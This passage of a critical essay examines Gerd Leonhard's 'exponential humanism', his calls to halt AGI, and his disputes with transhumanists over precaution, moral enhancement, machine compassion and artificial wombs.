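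Leonhard calls his position "exponential humanism", which means using fast-growing technology as a tool and investing as much in humanity as in technology. He repeated the demand for equal investment almost word for word in the 2025 slides. He is vague about what the money would buy, and in the book he wants to spend some of it on defining what exponential humanism "may actually entail". In the slides he gives more concrete advice about habits, telling people to keep doing their own thinking, value effort and resist an obsession with efficiency. This is reasonable advice for individuals, but it does little to address a problem he blames on the economic system. He also recommends keeping language teaching in schools, which is a better example of public investment in human abilities.

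On the economic problem, Leonhard keeps asking who is "mission control for humanity". He doesn't want Silicon Valley or the most powerful countries to take that role for revenue. He expects markets to make the problem worse, because replacing human interaction with technology is worth trillions of dollars a year.

In October 2016 Leonhard wrote an open letter to the Partnership on AI, whose members were Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. He updated it in January 2017, after Apple joined, as *Open letter to the Partnership on AI (take 2)*. In the letter he asks whether the companies would give up serious profits when a project might have too many bad consequences, and what their position is on the singularity and transhumanism. He warns that going ahead without a global framework of digital ethics could create "a special kind of hell". To his credit, he disclosed that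 he had given talks for almost all of these companies. But the letter consists mostly of questions, which the companies were free to ignore.

His later proposals rely more on outside control. Peter Van, a colleague at his agency, reported in *Will we need another 'Oppenheimer moment' to take action on our future?* (2019) that Leonhard wanted treaties on human genome editing and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He also wanted a kind of driver's licence for politicians, and a council of wise men and women to act as mission control. In the Forbes article, the council became a Global Digital Ethics Council that would advise governments and businesses. He has also proposed a Humanity Protection Agency. An advisory council would be much easier to set up than a binding treaty, but also much easier to disregard. Leonhard doesn't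 say who would choose the council's members, or what would happen if the United States or China rejected their advice.

He has also changed how much caution he asks for. In 2015 he wanted to apply the precautionary principle, which holds back a technology that might cause grave harm until there is good evidence that it's safe. Companies connecting the world's devices would have had to show their products weren't harmful before going much further. By the 2017 letter he wanted "a better mix of precaution and pro-action", where proaction means protecting the freedom to innovate and considering what is lost by not acting. In 2021 he still wanted a balance, but added that some things should never be tried because their consequences may be irreversible.

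These statements are easier to reconcile if the right amount of caution depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A company can withdraw a bad translation app, but nobody can recall a genetic change that has passed to someone's grandchildren. Leonhard comes close to this rule when he writes that people probably can't dabble in AGI and then recover from failure. The rule would be a better guide than "balance", because a regulator can't work out from "balance" what to do in any particular case.

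### From merging to replacement

In 2016 Leonhard worried most about people merging with machines. He was thankful that a self-improving superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, was "not yet on the immediate horizon". By 2025 he was most concerned about machines that would replace people, and he was campaigning to stop companies from building them.

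This is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind, because he was already complaining in June 2015 that the world had no treaty on AGI. Kurzweil's forecast also helps explain the shift, although Leonhard doesn't put it this way. Someone who accepts the forecast but refuses to merge with machines has to expect machines to be in charge. The remaining option is to stop the machines from getting that far, which is what Leonhard now wants.

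His page *HALT AGI!* calls for a halt "until it's safe to proceed" and urges readers to sign a statement against superintelligence. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities backed the Future of Life Institute's statement, published in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and the public supports it. The institute's own polling found that the public generally agreed, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*, but the institute is not an ideal pollster because it campaigns for a ban.

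Leonhard also reposted the institute's earlier letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. His name appears underneath only as part of his usual email signature, which includes his websites and addresses. Neither the repost nor the campaign page establishes that he signed.

Leonhard makes his most detailed recent case for regulation in the November 2025 interview with Müller. It ran in a sponsored supplement to the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, so it is good evidence of his opinions but not of what the newspaper thinks of them. He says that nobody would survive an arms race for superintelligence, and that regulation is still possible but might not be by 2030 or even earlier. He suggests, for example, a legal limit on the performance of the chips that make superintelligence possible, and compares this to restrictions on nuclear reactors that produce a certain kind of plutonium.

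A limit on each chip would not be enough, because developers train large models on many thousands of chips at once and could buy more of the permitted ones. The law would also have to limit the total. Another problem with the nuclear comparison is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the bombs they already had. A similar treaty for AGI might leave the most powerful systems with the companies and governments that built them first, the owners Leonhard would least want.

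"Until it's safe" has the same weakness. An AGI that never disobeyed its owner would be safe in the sense of being controllable, but its owner could still use it to replace millions of workers or to watch everyone else. That is close to the hell in Leonhard's book, where the problem is "those who own them". The October 2025 statement partly addresses this by also requiring public support. Leonhard's slogan omits that condition, although he plainly cares about it.

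In 2026 Leonhard's talks centred on control. *Gerd Leonhard's New Keynote on the AI Emergency Explained* (September 2026) is about AI agents that make decisions and act on people's behalf. In *Gerd Leonhard's Keynote on AI and the Human Future* (November 2026), he asked a Barcelona audience who controls the future. His language has also become darker. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (September 2026), he recommends a text on how too much AI "will lead to humanity's demise" and calls it very astute. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier outlook, which was 90 percent positive.

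In *The Rise of The Bad Future and Europe's New Mandate to Lead* (2026), Leonhard associates the "Bad Future", which puts power over purpose and technology over humanity, with the United States, and says Europe should lead the way to the good one. In 2016 he had already described Europe as stuck between America and China, and more concerned than either with rights and well-being. But European regulation alone can't stop a laboratory in California or Beijing, so his AGI campaign would still need the cooperation of the United States and China, the countries he presents as the problem.

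### Babel and Jerusalem

Leonhard welcomed Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which appeared on 25 May 2026. In *We are a desire, not an algorithm*, he says that he isn't religious but that his core ideas run "completely parallel" to the Vatican's warnings. He says the pope "precisely" mirrors his idea of Hellven in describing a choice between building a new Tower of Babel, which Leonhard describes as a grandiose and dehumanising technocratic project, and building Jerusalem piece by piece through shared responsibility.

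Leonhard and Leo XIV do agree about power. The encyclical calls for "disarming" AI, which a passage quoted in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* explains as preventing technology from dominating humanity, freeing it from monopolistic control and opening it to debate. Leonhard has been asking for much the same since his letter to the Partnership on AI. Both also oppose transhumanism, which Leo XIV (2026) discusses alongside posthumanism in the third chapter of *Magnifica Humanitas*, among the "underlying narratives" of the digital age.

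"Precisely" overstates the match with Hellven. Babel and Jerusalem correspond only to the fork, and only roughly. Leonhard judges a technology mainly by its results, so an AI that cured cancer and left people free would belong to his heaven. In the biblical story, the builders' pride is already a fault, and finishing the tower would not have made it any better. The same chapter of the encyclical ends with "Two cities and two loves", a phrase that recalls Augustine. He taught that the city founded on love of God and the city founded on love of self remain mingled until the last judgement, an idea closer to Hellven as a mixture.

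They differ most over why humanity is worth protecting. For the pope, humanity is a gift, "revealed in its fullness in Christ", as LaPresse (2026) quotes the encyclical. On that view, human worth doesn't depend on being better than machines at anything, so a perfectly empathetic robot would not threaten it. Leonhard can't use this argument. He often points to abilities such as empathy and creativity, which machines may come to match. He also writes in the same post that technology lacks "a soul", which machines could never have, but this is an odd word for a secular humanist to rely on without explaining it. He could say instead that people's lives matter because people can suffer, love and care how their lives go. That argument needs no theology, but it would also apply to a machine if one ever came to have such experiences.

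The pope also disagrees with transhumanists in a different way from Leonhard. A heading in the encyclical calls grace, the help Christians believe God freely gives, the authentic "more than human". Christianity has always taught that people are meant for something beyond their present condition, so the pope can share Kurzweil's wish to come closer to God while rejecting the idea that a larger neocortex would help. Leonhard offers no such higher state. He wants people to remain as they are, "with all our imperfections and inefficiencies", so he has to persuade them that ordinary human life is good enough to keep.

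## How transhumanists answer him

David Wood, a transhumanist, doubts that human nature is good enough to keep as it is. He hosted Leonhard at a London Futurists meeting in September 2016 and reviewed his book a few days later in *Two cheers for "Technology vs. Humanity"* (2016). The first cheer is for the book's examples of accelerating change. The second, louder cheer is for Leonhard's insistence that people weigh a technology's pros and cons before adopting it. Wood likes a slide in which people's attitude to an invention goes from "magic" to "manic" to "toxic", and he supports the proposed Humanity Protection Agency, which would restrain companies much as the US Environmental Protection Agency restrains polluters. He withholds the third cheer because he thinks Leonhard is too kind to human nature and too pessimistic about technology's potential to improve it.

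In April 2020, Leonhard also debated Calum Chace, a writer on AI and a colleague at his speaking agency. In *Announcing a special "Transhumanist vs. Humanist" Online-Debate*, Leonhard calls Chace a friend and lists their disagreements as pairs of slogans. For example, Leonhard wants to transcend technology rather than humanity, while Chace wants to transcend human limitations.

### The "lemming-like rush"

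Leonhard writes that transhumanism, with its "lemming-like rush to the edge of the universe", is the scariest option now available. Wood asks where this rush is and quotes three statements of transhumanism in reply.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, calls human nature "a half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould, but he hopes they will do it through "responsible use" of science. In *A Letter to Mother Nature* (2009), which the philosopher Max More read to a conference in Berkeley in 1999 and later posted, he thanks her for reason and empathy, complains about ageing, limited memory and poor impulse control, and announces seven amendments to the human constitution. These include new senses and a "metabrain" of sensors and processors to supplement the neocortex. More promises to make these changes "cautiously, intelligently,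 and in pursuit of excellence".

Wood's third piece of evidence is *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which Baily, Sandberg and colleagues first wrote in 1998. Four of the eight clauses in its current version mention risks. The declaration acknowledges that misused technology could destroy most or all of what people value, and calls for generous funding for work to prevent this.

These documents show that leading transhumanists know about the risks, so Leonhard is wrong if he means that they are unaware of them. But the documents aren't evidence of how transhumanists act when caution conflicts with their other goals. Wood also leaves out the less cautious parts of More's letter, such as the promise to defeat ageing by "any necessary means".

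Leonhard's best reply to transhumanists comes from Thomas (2024), whose *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* notes that More defines transhumanism partly as the study of the dangers of enhancement. But anyone who concluded that the dangers outweighed the benefits would seem to no longer be a transhumanist. If so, transhumanists can be cautious about how to enhance people but not about whether to enhance them at all, which is Leonhard's main question.

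The charge of rushing might seem to fit Zoltan Istvan better than Bostrom. At a festival debate that Edwards describes in *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature*, Istvan called death "a technical problem". He agreed that transhumanism is the world's most dangerous idea, but said that many dangerous ideas have been good for humanity. The speech Leonhard quotes from Istvan's novel calls the transhumanist future inevitable. Humanity+, the main transhumanist organisation, denies in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that its philosophy entails inevitable progress.

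Yet even the speaker in Istvan's novel wants scientists to guide the technology so that people don't sacrifice themselves to its power, so the comparison to lemmings doesn't fit. A reader should worry more that the speaker calls technology "undemocratic" by nature and trusts the strongest and brightest to direct it. Leonhard would have had much better evidence if he had objected to that instead.

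Leonhard also treats transhumanism as a unified movement when it is divided. Thomas distinguishes a libertarian wing, which stresses each person's right to upgrade, from a "techno-progressive" wing, which wants everyone to share the benefits. He adds that Kurzweil, whom Leonhard argues against most, rejects the label "transhumanist". Leonhard does limit his criticism to the reductionist views of "some transhumanists" in one passage of *Technology vs. Humanity*, but he should have kept that qualification throughout.

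### Is human nature good enough?

Leonhard wants to protect human emotion, unpredictability and mistakes. Wood replies that people are also short-sighted, vengeful and tribal, and that these traits are far more dangerous now that people have powerful weapons. He takes this argument from *Unfit for the future*, by the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012).

They start from the fact that for most of history people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only the land around them. Their moral feelings evolved to suit that life. People care more about friends than strangers and more about next year than next century, and feel little responsibility for harm they cause together with millions of others. These biases did limited damage in a village, but they make climate change and nuclear weapons very hard to manage.

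The argument also relies on harm being easier than help. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions at once, and the loss of any one of them can end it. So as technology improves, a small group can do more harm, and the power to protect everyone does not keep pace.

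Savulescu and Persson don't expect democracy to solve the problem. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If 10,001 such voters are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But if a bias towards the near future lowers each voter's accuracy to 49 percent, the majority's accuracy falls to about 2 percent. Real voters follow the same news and share biases, so they don't err independently and the result is less certain than in this calculation, but adding more biased voters still doesn't remove the bias.

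The two philosophers conclude that researchers should look for drugs, genetic changes or devices that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They want this moral enhancement alongside moral education, and they admit that the enhancement may never work.

The philosopher John Harris objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes him opposing any measure that would make immoral acts impossible instead of giving people reasons to refrain. Persson and Savulescu answer that a kind person already finds cruelty psychologically impossible, and nobody considers her less free for it. Their answer is good if the treatment works like a good upbringing.

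It doesn't cover their own thought experiment, the "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the atrocious ones. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they accept that the machine would restrict freedom but argue that protecting victims would justify it. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, challenges Harris's side on the same point, arguing that anyone who defends the freedom to do wrong has to explain why it is worth more than the good conduct that would be gained without it.

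Leonhard would do better with another of Harris's objections. Harris doubts that any treatment could remove bad aversions and leave good ones alone, and he fears that a biological remedy for racism might also weaken family ties. Leonhard could add his own question about who is "mission control", because a government able to make its citizens kinder might also be able to make them more obedient. Savulescu and Persson concede a version of this problem, which is that the people who would develop and choose moral enhancements are the same people who supposedly need them.

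Leonhard could also turn the argument against Kurzweil. Persson and Savulescu hold that cognitive enhancement worsens the danger in one respect, because it speeds up science before people are good enough to handle the results. They don't want to stop cognitive enhancement, since faster research may be necessary to find the moral treatments. But on their premises, a link to the cloud that made people a million times cleverer and no kinder would be alarming, so Leonhard could accept their whole diagnosis and still refuse to merge with machines.

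Leonhard can't reply that human nature is fine, because he says himself that people fail to cooperate on problems they already have the technology to solve. He would have to argue that institutions can make up for people's flaws. The eradication of smallpox supports that argument, since people with ordinary moral psychology achieved it. Persson and Savulescu report that the disease killed 300 million people in the twentieth century and that a World Health Organization programme ended it between 1967 and 1977, which required work in every country. The example is less reassuring about nuclear war, which might leave nobody to try again, whereas a vaccination campaign can recover from a bad year.

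### Algorithms and compassion

In the debate, Chace defended the slogan "organisms are algorithms" against Leonhard's "humans are not just data". The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the same claim, and Briggs, a hostile blogger, quotes his argument for it. Harari argues that natural selection shaped every animal into a collection of algorithms, and that a calculation comes out the same whether the abacus is made of wood or plastic. He concludes that there is no reason to think living algorithms can do anything that silicon ones will never match.

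The argument works for calculation, since two beads plus two beads make four on any abacus, but the dispute is about whether pain or affection is a calculation. Jäger, in *Comparison of Organism and Algorithmic Capabilities*, rejects the argument's first step as well. He says that a computer's designers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, whereas an organism builds and maintains its own body and has no such division. This difference is real, but bacteria differ from computers in the same way, so it can't by itself explain what is special about human feeling.

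The two slogans don't contradict each other, because data are records and an algorithm is a procedure. A person might be a very complicated algorithm and still be much more than the browsing history a company holds on her. Leonhard has good reason to warn, in *Technology vs. Humanity*, that a system will reach misguided conclusions if its makers pretend their data about people are complete.

Chace also said that what matters is "our minds", whereas Leonhard said "our humanity". If a mind is an algorithm and nothing else about a person matters, then running it on a computer should preserve everything worth preserving. In the debate that Edwards describes, Susan Schneider, who calls herself a former transhumanist, argued instead that uploading would kill the original person and produce a copy. Leonhard could use her objection without taking a view on whether organisms are algorithms.

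Leonhard has made claims about both how well machines will handle emotion and whether they can feel it. In 2016 he predicted that machine intelligence would not include emotional intelligence "for the foreseeable future". He also wrote that machines "cannot be compassionate" and can at best simulate compassion well. Wood immediately attacked the prediction, citing robots that help children with autism and apps that help people manage worry.

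The prediction now looks wrong. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht report four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read accounts of good or bad experiences and compared an AI's written reply with replies from people, including trained crisis responders in one experiment. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate, even when the researchers told them which replies came from the AI. The participants were onlookers judging single messages, so the result doesn't show that an AI could comfort a grieving friend for a year or hold the attention of Leonhard's two-year-old. But writing a reply that people find compassionate is part of emotional intelligence, and machines can now do it very well.

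Another 2025 paper offers more support for Leonhard's view. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin and colleagues report nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received replies about their own emotional situations. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than did participants who believed an AI had written them. People seem to want somebody to care about them as well as say the right words.

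Neither paper measures whether a machine feels anything. A machine could get the highest score in every such experiment and feel nothing, so the results neither refute nor support Leonhard's claim about feeling. His case against replacing carers with machines may not depend on that claim. If patients want a person to care about them, a hospital that secretly gives them a chatbot is cheating them, however good the messages are.

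### Who bears the burden of proof?

In the debate, Leonhard argued that the precautionary principle should govern exponential change. Under the strict version of that principle in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, whoever proposes an activity has to show that it is safe. Chace nearly reverses this. He would adopt a technology that solves a big problem unless people can "confidently forecast significant harm".

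Max More developed a third rule, which *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) sets out in detail. It puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Decision-makers should also count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, and treat natural risks as seriously as technological ones. Any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and irreversible harms should take priority over temporary ones.

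Leonhard is unfair to associate this principle with "uninhibited proactivity", because More allows restrictions when the harm is likely and serious enough. More, in turn, unfairly accuses the precautionary principle of always assuming the worst case, even though he acknowledges that weaker versions apply only to serious or irreversible harm and that some require cost-effective measures.

Leonhard's book is also more moderate than his position in the debate. In excerpts he posted in *New Podcast*, Leonhard (2019) warns that too much precaution could paralyse people with fear, drive research underground and delay an end to cancer. He objects that an approach that worked while technology was weak may fail once each doubling is enormous.

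The three rules differ most when people know little. Suppose a new device would help many patients but has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of doing permanent damage. Strict precaution blocks it until somebody shows that it is safe. Chace's rule lets it through, because a one-in-ten chance is not a confident forecast of harm. More's rule weighs the possible damage against the suffering of patients who go without. Oddly, the less anyone knows about a technology's dangers, the more easily it passes Chace's rule. But strict precaution can deny dying patients a treatment for lack of evidence that only using the treatment could provide.

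In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) describe the underlying choice as one between fixing problems along the way and resolving them beforehand. The case for resolving them beforehand is strongest where a mistake can't be undone. Wood thinks transhumanists have options besides stopping and rushing. In another post on his blog, he imagines travellers who see a lush valley beyond a dangerous river. He suggests they take time to look for a safer crossing, an approach Leonhard could readily accept.

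### Artificial wombs

Artificial wombs are a good test of these rules. Leonhard writes that growing a baby entirely outside a woman's body would be "utterly dehumanising and detrimental" for the baby, and he called it "jerk tech" at Wood's meeting. Several women told Wood in the pub afterwards that only a man could be so dismissive. They weren't sure they would use the technology but wanted to keep the option open. But some women share Leonhard's unease. In *The chilling future of pregnancy without women*, Sodha calls rows of foetuses growing in tanks a dystopia.

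The existing devices are much more limited. Sodha reports that researchers have tested them only on lambs, that they are meant to support very premature babies, and that a machine able to replace a whole pregnancy is a long way off. Critics whom Lantos quotes think "artificial womb" is the wrong name, because the devices replace the amnion and placenta, not the womb.

For a baby born too early to survive in an ordinary incubator, Chace's rule and More's both favour careful use of the device once the animal results are good enough. The problem is big, and the baby faces a known danger while the device's dangers are partly hypothetical. Strict precaution could forbid even a first trial, since nobody can prove beforehand that the device will do no harm. A sensible version of precaution would involve comparing the device with the baby's other chances, and would probably lead to the same conclusion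 as More's rule.

Strict precaution would forbid a whole pregnancy in a machine, perhaps for ever, because nobody could show that it is safe for children without first gestating some that way. Chace's rule might allow it as an answer to infertility, since nobody could confidently forecast the harm to a kind of child who has never existed, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to make a child the first experiment. More's rule requires decision-makers to consider everyone affected, including the child, but gives no clear answer while the probability of harm is unknown.

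Wood answers Leonhard with the history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. In an early poll for *Life*, 39 percent of women and 45 percent of men doubted that a child conceived this way would feel love for family. One protester wrote in a note left on a Californian fertility doctor's car that test-tube babies have no souls. In 1978 the bioethicist Leon Kass warned that the humanness of human life was at stake. Wood sees a strong resemblance between Kass's warnings and Leonhard's book, and notes that society adapted to IVF without much difficulty and that it brought many couples great joy.

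The comparison shows that people can feel certain that a technology is dehumanising and be wrong, but it doesn't show that Leonhard is wrong about artificial wombs. An IVF embryo spends days in a laboratory and then months in a woman's body, whereas a full artificial womb would replace the pregnancy too. It would have to imitate the chemical interactions between mother and baby that Sodha mentions, and IVF's success is no evidence that engineers can do this.

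Part of Leonhard's objection would remain even if they could. "Detrimental" is a claim about the baby's welfare, which doctors could eventually check, but "dehumanising" seems to mean that something would be wrong even if the child were healthy, loved and happy. Rules about the burden of proof can't settle this, because they determine who must provide evidence of harm but don't define harm. Leonhard would have to explain what such a child had lost, and the IVF case is a reason not to assume the answer is obvious.

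### Reviewers, rivals and scholars

Leonhard's book received friendly attention even from people he criticises. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Thomas counts among transhumanist organisations, published an uncritical *Interview with Gerd Leonhard and his New Book TECHNOLOGY vs. HUMANITY* (2016). In it, Leonhard said he hoped the debate would not become a bitter conflict between humanists and transhumanists.

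In *Book review*, written for the privacy association IAPP, Gabrielson (2016) loved the book and filled its margins with notes, but observed that its prose is mainly rhetorical questions. IAPP wasn't a disinterested publisher, since it had booked Leonhard as a keynote speaker for that November. Wood was much harder on Leonhard, and guessed from the book's factual errors that he had produced it in a rush.

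Scholars seem to have engaged with Leonhard far less than reviewers and other futurists have. Like Leonhard, Thomas complains that enthusiasts for enhancement ignore the economic system that will shape it, but Thomas draws on the philosopher Theodor Adorno and academic work on posthumanism to develop the point.
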